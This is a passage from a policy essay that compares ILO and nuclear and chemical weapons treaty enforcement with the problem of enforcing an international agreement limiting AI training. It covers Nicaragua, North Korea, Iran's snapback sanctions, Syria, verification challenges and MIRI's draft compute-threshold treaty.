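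Nicaragua is now testing the same rules. Employers' delegates complained in 2023, after the government jailed business leaders and closed their federation. The ILO's *Queja en la que se alega el incumplimiento por parte de Nicaragua* (2025) records that the government answered none of the ILO's letters and did not respond to a proposed visit. In February 2025, Nicaragua gave notice that it would leave the ILO. The Governing Body still ordered an inquiry in March, and in June it appointed three commissioners, from Argentina, Colombia and Mexico.

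The inquiry had still not begun by the end of March 2026. The obstacle was partly money, and a government has little reason to fear an inquiry that the ILO cannot pay for. According to the European Union, other members had fallen behind on their dues and the ILO was cutting costs across its supervisory work. The ILO's staff had drawn up a smaller budget for the inquiry, but the EU thought the draft decision still did not guarantee that it would start, so it backed an amendment from the employers to ensure that it did.

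Nicaragua's notice of withdrawal from the ILO expires in February 2027. If it has paid what it owes, it will leave then, and there may be no report by that date. The Governing Body has maintained, correctly, that Nicaragua remains bound by every convention it has ratified, but the government seems little concerned by this. *La estrategia del "mendigo apestoso" de Ortega y Murillo* (Gutiérrez, 2026) observes that the government has also been quitting other international bodies while keeping its ties with those that finance it. If so, its lenders have more influence over it than the ILO does.

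### Which states settled

Qatar, Guatemala and Saudi Arabia each wanted something from abroad, such as a successful World Cup or access to markets, that a damning report might have put at risk. The concessions also posed little threat to their governments. The complaints against Qatar and Saudi Arabia concerned forced labour, wages and inspection, and neither country had to permit free unions because neither has ratified the conventions on them. The complaint against Guatemala did concern unions, but its elected government did not regard them as a threat to its survival.

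In Poland, Nicaragua, Venezuela and Belarus, the ILO was asking rulers to tolerate independent organisations that they saw as political enemies. This seems to be the clearest difference between the states that settled and those that did not, although West Germany does not fit, since it could have relaxed its hiring rules without endangering the state.

Wealth explains less than it seems to about why these complaints were closed. Qatar could pay for an ILO office and Guatemala could not, yet the complaint against Qatar and the second one against Guatemala each took 41 months from filing to closure. The complaint against Saudi Arabia took only 17. Wealth may have helped the Gulf states get a friendlier hearing and gentler terms, but this is difficult to prove.

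Allies did not prevent an inquiry into any state. Poland had the Soviet bloc's support, and Nicaragua and Venezuela could count on Russia and Cuba. Friendly governments may be more useful later, when members decide whether to go as far as invoking Article 33.

There is little evidence that a seat on the Governing Body helps a state get a complaint dismissed. Saudi Arabia won a seat in 2017, which al-bab's *Saudi Arabia elected to UN body promoting workers' rights* (2017) deplores, but that gave it only one vote in 56. The complainants' consent appears to matter more. Saudi Arabia failed to get its case dismissed while the unions objected, and succeeded once they had signed.

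This gives the complainants bargaining power, but they can use it only once per complaint. The unions could have asked the Governing Body to suspend the Saudi case and close it only after, say, the first two rounds of joint inspections. The Saudis might have refused to sign on those terms, but then the unions would at least have learned how far they could trust the promises before giving up the complaint.

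## Defiance of nuclear and chemical weapons treaties

The governments that defied the ILO did not have to let its investigators in, and no other state had to punish them. Arms control treaties are stricter on both points. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear material, under a system known as safeguards. If the inspectors cannot account for the material, they report to the IAEA's Board of Governors, where 35 states decide by majority whether the inspected state is in breach. Under the IAEA's rules, the Board must report a breach to the UN Security Council, which can order binding sanctions.

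The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its members can suspend an offender's rights and take grave cases to the Security Council.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but accepted safeguards only in 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors tested this claim with samples from its nuclear complex at Yongbyon. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, so they could date the separation by measuring the americium in each sample. The results suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium in several batches over about three years. American satellite photographs also showed what looked like two hidden waste stores, whose contents might have revealed the true total.

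In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect the two sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the IAEA's Board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council, which only called on it to reconsider its withdrawal. China, which had made clear that it opposed sanctions, abstained. The IAEA imposed the first penalty in June 1994, fourteen months after the finding, by suspending most of its technical aid to North Korea, which had unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of past plutonium production. North Korea left the agency three days later.

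By then the United States was preparing sanctions and reinforcing its troops in South Korea, and North Korea was warning that sanctions would mean war. In October 1994 the two governments agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, longer than anything else outsiders have achieved there, but it postponed the question of the missing plutonium.

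The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that it needed only one more day because it had suspended its 1993 notice one day before it would have taken effect. The other parties have never formally decided whether the withdrawal was lawful.

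The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003. China and Russia opposed any penalty, and the Council only expressed concern. Meanwhile North Korea was extracting plutonium from some 8,000 fuel rods that inspectors had monitored until December 2002. It tested a nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council imposed its first broad sanctions, and China voted in favour. This was thirteen and a half years after the first finding against North Korea. The delay had little to do with verification, since inspectors had detected the false declaration within months of arriving.

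The later sanctions were severe. The 2017 rounds banned exports of coal, textiles and seafood and capped oil imports, and North Korea's recorded exports fell by more than 80 per cent the following year. The sanctions evidently hurt, because at a summit in Hanoi in 2019 Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the United States agreed to lift the main ones. Donald Trump thought the offer too small. But the sanctions had come too late to prevent North Korea from building a nuclear arsenal, and Kim was now bargaining over part of it. Outside estimates now put the whole arsenal at around 50 warheads.

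The Council is no longer united. China and Russia vetoed further sanctions in 2022. In 2024 Russia, which was by then buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, ended the mandate of the UN experts who monitored compliance with existing sanctions. Those sanctions remain legally binding because the United States could veto any attempt to lift them. Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009. The IAEA now relies mainly on satellite images.

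### Iran and the snapback rule

The Security Council acted faster against Iran. Exiles revealed two secret nuclear sites in 2002, and the IAEA Board found Iran in breach in September 2005. The first UN sanctions followed fifteen months later, in December 2006. Russia and China voted for them after weakening the text. Iran had already retaliated for its referral to the Council by withdrawing the wider access it had been giving inspectors voluntarily.

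More UN sanctions followed, and from 2012 American and European measures cut deeply into Iran's oil sales. In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent (a bomb needs about 90), to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, and to resolve disputes over access to suspect sites within 24 days. In return the Council lifted its sanctions, subject to snapback.

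Normally, new sanctions need nine votes in the Council and no veto, so Russia or China could have protected Iran if it cheated. Snapback allowed the old sanctions to return without such a vote. A government that believed Iran was breaking the deal would first complain to a commission of the parties and then, if necessary, to their foreign ministers. This would take about 35 days. If that failed, the government could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution.

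The rule had three drawbacks. A government could start the snapback process without an independent body confirming the breach, the right to use snapback expired on 18 October 2025, and it could restore only penalties that the Council had already agreed on. Russia and China accepted the rule because they wanted the deal.

The United States abandoned the deal first. In 2018 Trump withdrew and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept within the limits. Snapback worked only against Iran, so Iran's only remedy was to stop complying too. It began to exceed the limits a year later. When the United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected the attempt, mostly because the United States had left the deal. From 2021 Iran reduced the inspectors' access and enriched some uranium to 60 per cent.

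### Iran from the 2025 finding to the present

Between June 2020 and November 2024, the IAEA Board passed five resolutions pressing Iran to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites (IAEA, 2025). It did not find Iran in breach of its non-proliferation obligations until 12 June 2025, when it voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions (Murphy, 2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. Iran called the finding political and said it had ordered a new enrichment site (Iran International).

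Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Israel had been preparing for months, so the finding probably did not cause the attack. But Iran accused the IAEA of clearing the way for it, and on 25 June the Iranian parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August, seven weeks before the mechanism expired. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a procedure for new inspections, but the Europeans thought it inadequate. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes, and the sanctions returned on 28 September, three and a half months after the Board's finding.

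Snapback therefore worked as designed, and no veto could stop it. However, Russia and China declared the sanctions void and said they would not apply them. China was also buying most of Iran's oil despite American sanctions, so the UN measures probably added little pressure. The Board's majority appears to regard the UN sanctions as valid, because its June 2026 resolution, IAEA (2026), refers to verification that the Security Council requires.

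Each new step also gave Iran an occasion to withdraw more cooperation. When the Board passed another critical resolution in November 2025, Iran cancelled the September agreement on inspections (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and nuclear sites came under attack again (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). American forces launched further strikes in July.

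By late November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to the sites bombed in 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter took place at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working in June 2025, but Iran has not said what happened to its enriched uranium. The IAEA had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

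Iran maintains that it will resume its safeguards obligations when conditions allow, but that talks on monitoring cannot proceed under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Its ambassador to the IAEA said that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from PressTV, the Iranian state broadcaster. The Western powers reply that the head of the IAEA sees no technical obstacle to inspections. Iran has some reason to fear that an inspector's report on its surviving uranium would help someone target the material, but its silence gives its enemies a reason to assume the worst. The bombing set back enrichment, but it also left the IAEA not knowing where the most dangerous material is.

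### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013 to avoid an American attack. Sarin, a nerve agent, had killed hundreds of people in a suburb of Damascus the month before. Russia and the United States agreed that Syria would give up its chemical weapons, and the Security Council endorsed the plan unanimously. The Council gave inspectors the right to enter any chemical weapons site and said it would impose binding measures if Syria failed to comply, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013).

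At the same meeting, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that the text did not allow coercion and that any violation must be "100 per cent proven". He was right about the text, because the promised measures would need a new resolution, which Russia could veto. The Iran deal, reached two years later, did not have this weakness.

Under the agreement, Syria shipped most of its declared chemicals abroad for destruction in 2014, and inspectors later confirmed the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). But the declaration was incomplete, and attacks continued. In 2015 the Council set up a joint UN and OPCW team to identify those responsible, and in August 2016 the team reported that Syrian government forces had used chlorine.

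Western governments then proposed sanctions on people and organisations linked to the attacks, along with an arms embargo. Nine Security Council members voted in favour in February 2017, but Russia and China vetoed the draft (UN News, *Russia, China block Security Council action on use of chemical weapons*, 2017). That autumn, Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the team's mandate. The team closed on 17 November, three weeks after blaming Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun (Sanders-Zakre, *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*). The United States had already fired missiles at a Syrian airbase in response to that attack, and it struck again with Britain and France in 2018. No treaty body authorised either action.

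The OPCW's members got round the veto in June 2018 by voting to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself. Its new team reported in April 2020 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once in March 2017. In July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved and any others it still had, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration, but Syria did none of this.

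On 21 April 2021 the members suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Executive Council and hold office in the organisation. DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog* reports a vote of 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, well above the required two-thirds. No member had received this penalty before, and it came four years and eight months after the first finding of use.

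Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension largely symbolic. Syria remained a party to the convention, with all its duties, and could still attend meetings. It kept refusing to cooperate with the team that named perpetrators, and it held up talks on its declaration for more than two years by denying a visa to an OPCW expert. In November 2023 the members took a more practical step, agreeing on measures to restrict transfers of chemicals to Syria (OPCW, 2023).

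Syria cooperated only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government opened sites and handed over boxes of documents. The OPCW now suspects that more than 100 sites were involved in the programme, in addition to the 26 that Assad declared. In May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Despite this cooperation, the OPCW withdrew its staff for some weeks in spring 2026 for security reasons, and 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before the Syrian army could account for them.

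In 2021, OPCW members said they would restore Syria's rights once it had completed all three tasks. They later required only progress, in a decision that OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) says sets no precedent. They restored the rights on 9 July 2026, although Syria had still not completed the tasks. Ten days earlier, 19 of the 26 open questions about its declaration remained unresolved, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. The members chose to reward a new government early, as the ILO did with Myanmar in 2012. The case for doing so was stronger in Syria, where inspectors were already visiting sites and finding weapons.

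Syria has since destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). Sanctions and isolation may have weakened Assad, but a military defeat removed him, and the suspension of Syria's vote can have contributed very little to his removal.

### Access compared with the ILO

Weapons inspectors have a legal right of entry that an ILO Commission of Inquiry lacks. All three governments still kept inspectors out when it suited them, and the inspectors could not force their way in. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows parties to request a challenge inspection, but none has ever done so, in Syria or anywhere else.

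The right to inspect still has value, because a refusal can itself be a breach. North Korea's refusal to open two sites was central to the finding against it, whereas Myanmar broke no ILO rule by turning the commissioners away in 1998. But weapons inspectors lose more evidence than the ILO's commissioners did when a state shuts them out. The commissioners could still interview refugees and read the army's written orders, but refugees can't tell the IAEA how much enriched uranium is left under a bombed building in Iran. An AI agreement would face a similar problem if the evidence of a breach were inside a few data centres.

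### Binding penalties

The ILO can only invite its members to review their relations with a defiant state, whereas the Security Council can order states to stop trading with it. The effect on North Korea was obvious in its trade figures. The OPCW's suspension of Syria was more like the ILO's exclusion of Myanmar from its meetings in 1999, since both governments could easily do without what they lost.

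Even the heaviest penalties did not produce lasting compliance. The three governments gave up the most when they struck bargains. North Korea froze its reactor in 1994, Syria agreed to surrender its chemical weapons in 2013, and Iran accepted limits in 2015. Each was under sanctions or the threat of sanctions or force, and each had something to gain by agreeing. Qatar and Guatemala settled with the ILO similarly, though under far less pressure. The weapons bargains ended when either side stopped keeping them, and the United States is mainly responsible for ending the one with Iran.

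### The veto

No country has a veto at the ILO or the OPCW, and both organisations adopted measures over the objections of Russia and China. They could do so partly because the measures placed little burden on other states. The Security Council's measures are far more burdensome, and its permanent members guard their right to block them. Even without a veto, an organisation can be slow to act, as the ILO's long delay over Belarus shows.

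Snapback was the only mechanism in these cases that could impose binding sanctions without facing a veto, and it existed because all five permanent members had agreed in advance to its use against Iran. North Korea, Iran and Syria each had to rely on a permanent member for protection, which could fail, as it did when China voted for sanctions on North Korea in 2006. In a dispute over an AI agreement, the United States and China could each veto sanctions against themselves.

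## How far the ILO's experience carries over to AI

If vetoes block binding sanctions, an AI agreement will have to rely largely on reports, complaints and publicity, the ILO's everyday methods. The ILO's record with these methods across all its members is more encouraging than the three Article 33 cases. Romano reports that between 1964 and 1995 the ILO's supervisors counted 2,107 cases, about 66 a year, in which a government changed its law or practice to meet a convention after they had commented on it. The count leaves out governments that changed their laws before ratifying, but it surely includes some that would have acted anyway.

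### What changes law and what changes behaviour

A statistical comparison can give better evidence of cause and effect. *International Monitoring and Labor Rights* (Ma 2025), a Harvard working paper, compares two ILO committees that both report on the freedom to form unions and bargain collectively. The Committee of Experts relies mainly on governments' own reports. The Committee on Freedom of Association, created in 1951, acts on complaints from national and international unions and employers' organisations. It can examine any ILO member, even one that has not ratified the conventions on unions. It asks the government for a reply, reports its findings and usually follows the case for two or three years.

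When a government writes its own report, it can satisfy readers by passing a law. This is harder when unions can tell the committee that the police are still arresting their members, so Ma expected complaints to change behaviour as well as law.

The test used an index of union rights in 177 countries from 1985 to 2012. Its compilers looked for 37 kinds of violation in the annual reports of the ILO, the US State Department and the international union movement. Of these, 21 are violations in law, such as a ban on strikes, and 16 are violations in practice, such as the murder of a union member. A country loses a set number of points for each kind of violation reported in a year.

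Ma treated a country as monitored by the Committee of Experts once it had ratified both main conventions on unions. Only 23 countries did so during the period. Ma matched each with countries that had not ratified both but were similar in income, trade, democracy and other respects, and compared how their scores changed. The newly monitored countries' laws improved by 0.15 to 0.2 standardised units, although from the fourth year the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. Their behaviour did not measurably change.

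Ma compared the number of new complaints committee reports on a country in one year with the change in the country's score the next, controlling for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends. Each report was associated with a small gain, about 0.07 points for law and 0.11 for behaviour, on scales of roughly 28 points each. It would take about 13 reports to raise a country's behaviour score by 1.5 points, the amount it loses if employers make people stay out of a union to keep their jobs. The average country faced around six complaints over the 28 years, each with two or three years of reports, so it would have needed most of that time to gain 1.5 points.

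Complaints might also work better simply because they arrive unexpectedly. To check this, Ma looked at 1,651 unscheduled requests for information about unions that the Committee of Experts sent to governments, and found no detectable effect. This suggests the source of the information matters more than the timing.

These results call for some caution. A government that ratifies a convention may already be planning to reform its laws, so the Committee of Experts may have contributed little to the improvement. Unions tend to complain when conditions are unusually bad, and conditions may then recover without the ILO's help. Ma used a different statistical method for each committee, which makes the two effects hard to compare. The committees are also less different than they look, because unions can send comments directly to the Committee of Experts (Bueno and Landau 2026, *Enforcing Workers'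 Rights against State and Corporate Actors in International Law*).

The index has its own weaknesses. It relies partly on the ILO's reports, although the improvement after complaints was only slightly smaller when Ma removed the violations that only the ILO had recorded. It is also crude, since a country that allows only state-run unions loses just 1.5 points, and one murder of a unionist lowers a country's score as much as fifty.

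Cambodia shows that a state's labour law can improve without a measurable improvement in its behaviour. In 1999 the United States promised Cambodia larger textile quotas if it complied with labour standards, and the two governments asked the ILO to monitor compliance. Cambodia ratified both conventions on unions the same year. Up to 2002 its score for labour law averaged 6.76 points above that of a weighted mix of similar countries, but its behaviour did not improve measurably. In January 2004 the international union federation complained to the ILO about the murder of two Cambodian union leaders.

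Ma's averages cover every kind of government, and defiant ones seem to respond less. Unions had already taken Belarus to the complaints committee in 1995, 1996 and 2000, according to the European Union's *111th International Labour Conference* (2023). ITUC-Asia Pacific's *Why democracy in Myanmar demands an Article 33 resolution not technical cooperation* reports that the committee considered Myanmar three times between June 2021 and June 2024. Both cases still ended in Article 33 measures. Unions can expose what a defiant government is doing, but they cannot make it comply.

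### Enforcement by outsiders

The ILO has help enforcing its rules. Menashe (2026), in *How International Labor Law Is Actually Enforced and Why It Matters*, argues that most enforcement now happens outside the organisation, through trade agreements, courts and companies' codes of conduct, and that these increasingly take their standards from the ILO. The ILO provides the rules and often the findings, while more powerful actors impose the penalties.

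Trade agreements give the clearest examples of enforcement against individual businesses. Under the current agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, a government can complain that a single factory is denying workers their union rights, and the penalty can fall directly on the business. The ILO's procedures apply only to states, so similar procedures for AI could not be used directly against a company.

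Courts have also used ILO standards to interpret other treaties. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights relied on them when it recognised a right to collective bargaining, without requiring the state concerned to have ratified the relevant ILO convention. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said it would interpret its regional treaty in light of ILO conventions and the opinions of ILO committees. Those opinions are not binding within the ILO, but a court can use them to decide what a binding treaty requires.

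Menashe acknowledges the objection that outside enforcers have their own aims. Critics accused the United States and the EU of letting politics decide when to enforce the labour conditions in their early tariff schemes. Companies' codes of conduct used to concentrate on wages, hours and safety and neglect unions, which reduce managers' control. Common rules were meant to assure governments that their competitors would follow the same rules, but they cannot do that if every enforcer applies its own version.

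Menashe replies that ILO standards have become the accepted benchmark, so a scheme that ignores them loses credibility. This answers concerns about the content of the rules better than concerns about the choice of targets. The United States can use ILO standards to decide what counts as forced labour, but they cannot make it act against a government it wants to do business with. The United States eased sanctions on Belarus and on allies of Myanmar's junta while the Article 33 measures against both countries were in force.

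Menashe thinks other fields could use the same approach if they had an authoritative benchmark. An AI agreement might provide one, for instance by defining a dangerous training run in terms that courts, insurers and chip exporters could adopt. But the ILO has had a century to build its authority and has adopted 191 conventions. The objection about self-interest is also stronger for AI. The United States would be the outsider with the most power to punish, through its control of advanced chips, and it wants to stay ahead of China. China would have good reason to suspect that any American penalty was meant to hold it back. An independent finding of breach would make this suspicion harder to justify, but would be unlikely to remove it.

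### Romano's attempt with the climate convention

The idea of borrowing from the ILO is not new. Romano wrote his 1996 study for governments that were designing a procedure to deal with non-compliance under the UN climate convention. He recommended that they let small expert committees examine cases before large political bodies did, keep one supervisory system for all later climate agreements, and start modestly and strengthen the system as members came to trust it. (The governments never completed the procedure, because they could not agree on who should sit on its committee.)

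Romano also warned that enforcement through the ILO was slow. An Article 26 complaint took three years on average, partly because the ILO's political bodies meet only at fixed times. The ILO's great strength was persistence. For example, its Governing Body pressed Chile about its unions every year from 1975 until 1990. Romano wrote that time is sometimes the only ally in human rights, but is "a major handicap" in environmental protection. Pollution accumulates and may do permanent damage, and a few states that keep breaking the rules can cancel out everyone else's efforts. He suggested that treaties should provide for interim measures during a case, as a few fishing agreements already did.

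### The time from complaint to measures

The three Article 33 cases took even longer on average than the complaints Romano described. The table measures each case from the filing of the complaint, except the second Myanmar case, which it measures from March 2022, when the Governing Body itself decided to order an inquiry. Each period ends with the Conference's resolution. Menashe dates the three resolutions to 14 June 2000, 12 June 2023 and 5 June 2025.

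| Case | Start | Start to inquiry report | Report to resolution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, first case | June 1996 | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| Belarus | June 2003 | 1.1 years | 18.9 years | 20.0 years |
| Myanmar, second case | March 2022 | 1.4 years | 1.8 years | 3.2 years |

More than four-fifths of the combined time passed after the commissioners had finished their reports, while governments, employers and unions decided what to do, so the commissioners were not the main cause of delay. The investigations could still have started sooner. The second Myanmar commission first met in late August 2022, five months after the Governing Body ordered the inquiry, according to the ILO's *Commission of Inquiry for Myanmar holds its first session* (2022).

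The totals also make the ILO look faster than it is, because they leave out the years of abuse before each case began and end with a request for action rather than compliance. In late 2024, twenty years after the inquiry into Belarus, the Committee of Experts still deplored a "total lack of progress", according to an ILO paper.

AI changes a great deal in such a period. When the Governing Body ordered the second Myanmar inquiry, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT. By the time the Conference adopted its resolution, several companies were selling AI agents that could write and test software on their own.

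The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train the most advanced models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold a year, the largest training run would become about 84 times bigger in 3.2 years, the length of the quickest Article 33 case. Epoch AI also estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a state that broke a compute threshold at the start of a case could train an equally capable model at the end with about one twenty-eighth of the computation. Past rates may not hold, but even a doubling each year would mean a ninefold increase in 3.2 years. By the time the Conference voted, the original breach would be small compared with what the same state could then do.

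### Who suffers from a breach

Forced labour in Myanmar mainly hurts people in Myanmar. Other countries may lose some trade to goods made under worse conditions, which was one reason governments founded the ILO. But most governments could ignore the junta's abuses with little harm to themselves, and they did. A state that trained an AI system beyond an agreed limit could endanger people everywhere, if the fears behind the limit were justified. Other governments would then have a much stronger reason to act than they had over Myanmar. In this respect, the weak response to the Article 33 resolutions may make the prospects for an AI agreement look worse than they are.

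However, those governments might respond by breaking the limit themselves. A government that fears falling behind a rival may trust its own AI programme more than sanctions. Each may also wait for another government to bear the cost of imposing them. Romano saw a similar problem in environmental treaties, whose formal dispute procedures no state had ever used. The damage was spread among so many countries that none had a strong incentive to bring a case, and few had a record clean enough to accuse another without fear of a counterclaim.

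The ILO's rule that a complainant need not have suffered harm would be well worth copying, because it would let a state object to a dangerous training run before the resulting model had hurt anyone. Allowing bodies other than governments to complain would also help, since they have less to fear from a counterclaim.

### Whether the harm can be undone

A government can free a prisoner, register a union or pay back wages years late. The prisoner does not get those years back, but the remedy is still worth having, so the ILO's patience can work. An AI model is a set of computer files, so a state that has trained a dangerous one can copy it quickly and cheaply, and no inspector could be certain that the state had deleted every copy. Later compliance would be worth very little if somebody had already used the model to do serious damage or had lost control of it.

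For some AI commitments, such as publishing the results of a safety test, being a year late probably does limited harm. Regular reports, reminders and technical help should suit these commitments, much as they suit labour inspection.

A limit on AI training needs faster enforcement than the ILO's. Independent fact-finding could still work, because it does not have to take years. The commissioners on Belarus finished about eight months after the Governing Body appointed them. But ten thousand H200 chips can reach the EU's compute threshold in about a month, so a training run could end long before even a quick inquiry reported. Romano's interim measures would therefore matter more for AI than they did for labour. The state would have to pause the suspected run during the inquiry, and refusing to pause would itself be a breach.

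Calling an AI case urgent would not be enough to ensure it was handled quickly. The ILO's complaints committee gives priority to cases involving human life or personal freedom, yet Romano found that many of those also took an extremely long time.

### Who can see a breach

Labour abuses have witnesses, such as the refugees who spoke to the commissioners on Myanmar. Romano says workers' organisations have the best first-hand information and the strongest motive to use it. Their complaints rarely fail for lack of evidence; according to Ma, the complaints committee has closed fewer than 5 per cent of its cases for that reason.

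Far fewer people would know the purpose of a secret training run. Some would be engineers who believed in the project, and most would have signed confidentiality agreements. In an authoritarian state, they could go to prison for speaking to a foreign inspector. Neighbours might notice a large data centre and its electricity supply, but they could not tell what the chips were calculating. The people the model might harm would know nothing about it. An AI agreement would therefore need technical verification much more than the ILO does.

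Ma's finding is still somewhat useful for AI. A government that reports on its own laboratories can announce a new safety law and leave its engineers' work unchanged, as Cambodia did with its factories. Reports from staff, outside researchers and chip suppliers would make this harder to hide. The engineers would need a confidential way to report and some protection afterwards. In Myanmar, the ILO provided these only after a court had sentenced people to death for contacting it.

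Romano warns that employers and workers can bring complaints at the ILO because they also help write its conventions. Governments might resist giving the same access to people who had no part in negotiating the AI agreement. The ILO also accepts complaints only from genuine organisations with a stake in the matter, which keeps the number of cases manageable. It is less clear who would qualify under an AI agreement. Few engineers at AI companies belong to unions, and a company's management would seldom report its own government.

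### What a violator stands to gain

Myanmar's army got free porters and cheap roads out of forced labour, and Lukashenko got rid of a political threat. A government that broke an AI limit could gain much more, perhaps a lasting military advantage, control of valuable new industries, or both. The temptation would also grow as others complied, because the violator would then be further ahead. Menashe notes that states that have agreed to cooperate on labour still face constant incentives to defect, so cooperation depends on reliable monitoring and enforcement. This reasoning applies even more strongly to AI.

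Ma presents the ILO study as a partial answer to Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, who argued in 1996 that demanding treaties need strong enforcement. The study shows that governments may change their behaviour without any threat of sanctions, but the typical change was about as large as dropping one restriction on unions. It provides very little evidence about whether reports and embarrassment could persuade a government to give up a technology that it thought would decide the next war.

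Whether the government complied would depend largely on how serious it believed the danger to be. If it expected an uncontrolled AI system to threaten its own survival, it would have a selfish reason to respect the limit, and might need only some assurance that its rivals were doing the same. ILO-style reports could help provide that. If it thought the danger exaggerated, it would see the limit as a sacrifice with no benefit, and no ILO method has been tested against such a strong temptation to break a commitment. For less demanding duties, such as reporting accidents or sharing test results, the bargains with Qatar and Guatemala are a more hopeful precedent.

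### Weak and powerful violators

The Conference has used Article 33 only against Belarus and Myanmar, which have small economies and were already under Western sanctions. Even so, China, Russia, Belarus and Laos objected to the latest resolution, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *The ILO Invocation of Article 33 on Myanmar* (2025), although the Conference adopted it by consensus.

The states most likely to violate a strict AI limit are the few that can train the most advanced models, above all the United States and China. The ILO has never tried measures against a country that powerful, and it took none against West Germany after an adverse finding. Neither the United States nor China has ratified either of the two main conventions on unions, so neither can face an Article 26 complaint under them. A powerful state can likewise avoid being bound by an AI agreement if it never joins.

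The ILO has nevertheless had some influence on China. After the army crushed the protests of 1989, an international union federation complained to the Committee on Freedom of Association about the killing and arrest of workers. China publicly rejected the complaint as interference in its internal affairs, and a labour ministry official, Zhang Wei, wrote to the ILO that the committee had made unjustifiable requests. In private, according to Ma, Zhang kept asking ILO staff what to do about the case. They advised him to send as much information as possible, because the committee would otherwise decide without hearing the government's side.

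By 1992 China had given the ILO the names of more than 100 detained labour activists and the charges against them. Unions and human rights groups used the list to campaign for their release, and many went free. China also began sending the ILO information about its labour laws. Ma credits the complaints with helping bring about several later reforms.

China is probably the most useful ILO case for thinking about a powerful violator. Publicity and persistent questions got information out of a government that nobody could punish. But China was isolated after 1989 and wanted to repair its reputation, so it was easier to influence than it is now. It also conceded nothing that threatened the Communist Party. It still allows only one union federation, and Ma notes that it has recently returned to a harder line on labour disputes. On this evidence, an AI agreement might get answers out of a great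 power, and perhaps some changes in its laws, but could not be expected to stop a project that its leaders considered vital.

Smaller countries that host data centres depend on imported chips and foreign customers, and many want to be seen as safe places to invest. This makes them more like Qatar before the World Cup than like China or the United States, and the threat of a public inquiry may well be enough to change their behaviour. If companies from the great powers wanted to train models abroad to avoid limits at home, the ILO's methods could make it harder for them to find a willing host.

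## Verifying AI limits when a state refuses access

A small country that earns money from foreign companies' data centres would probably let inspectors in. A government running its own secret project would not, and other states would have to work out from outside what it was doing. How much they could learn would depend partly on what they had set up before it refused.

### What the 2025 draft treaty would limit

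One of the few proposals with a full legal text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need prior approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need none. For further training of existing models, the ban would start at 10²³ FLOP.

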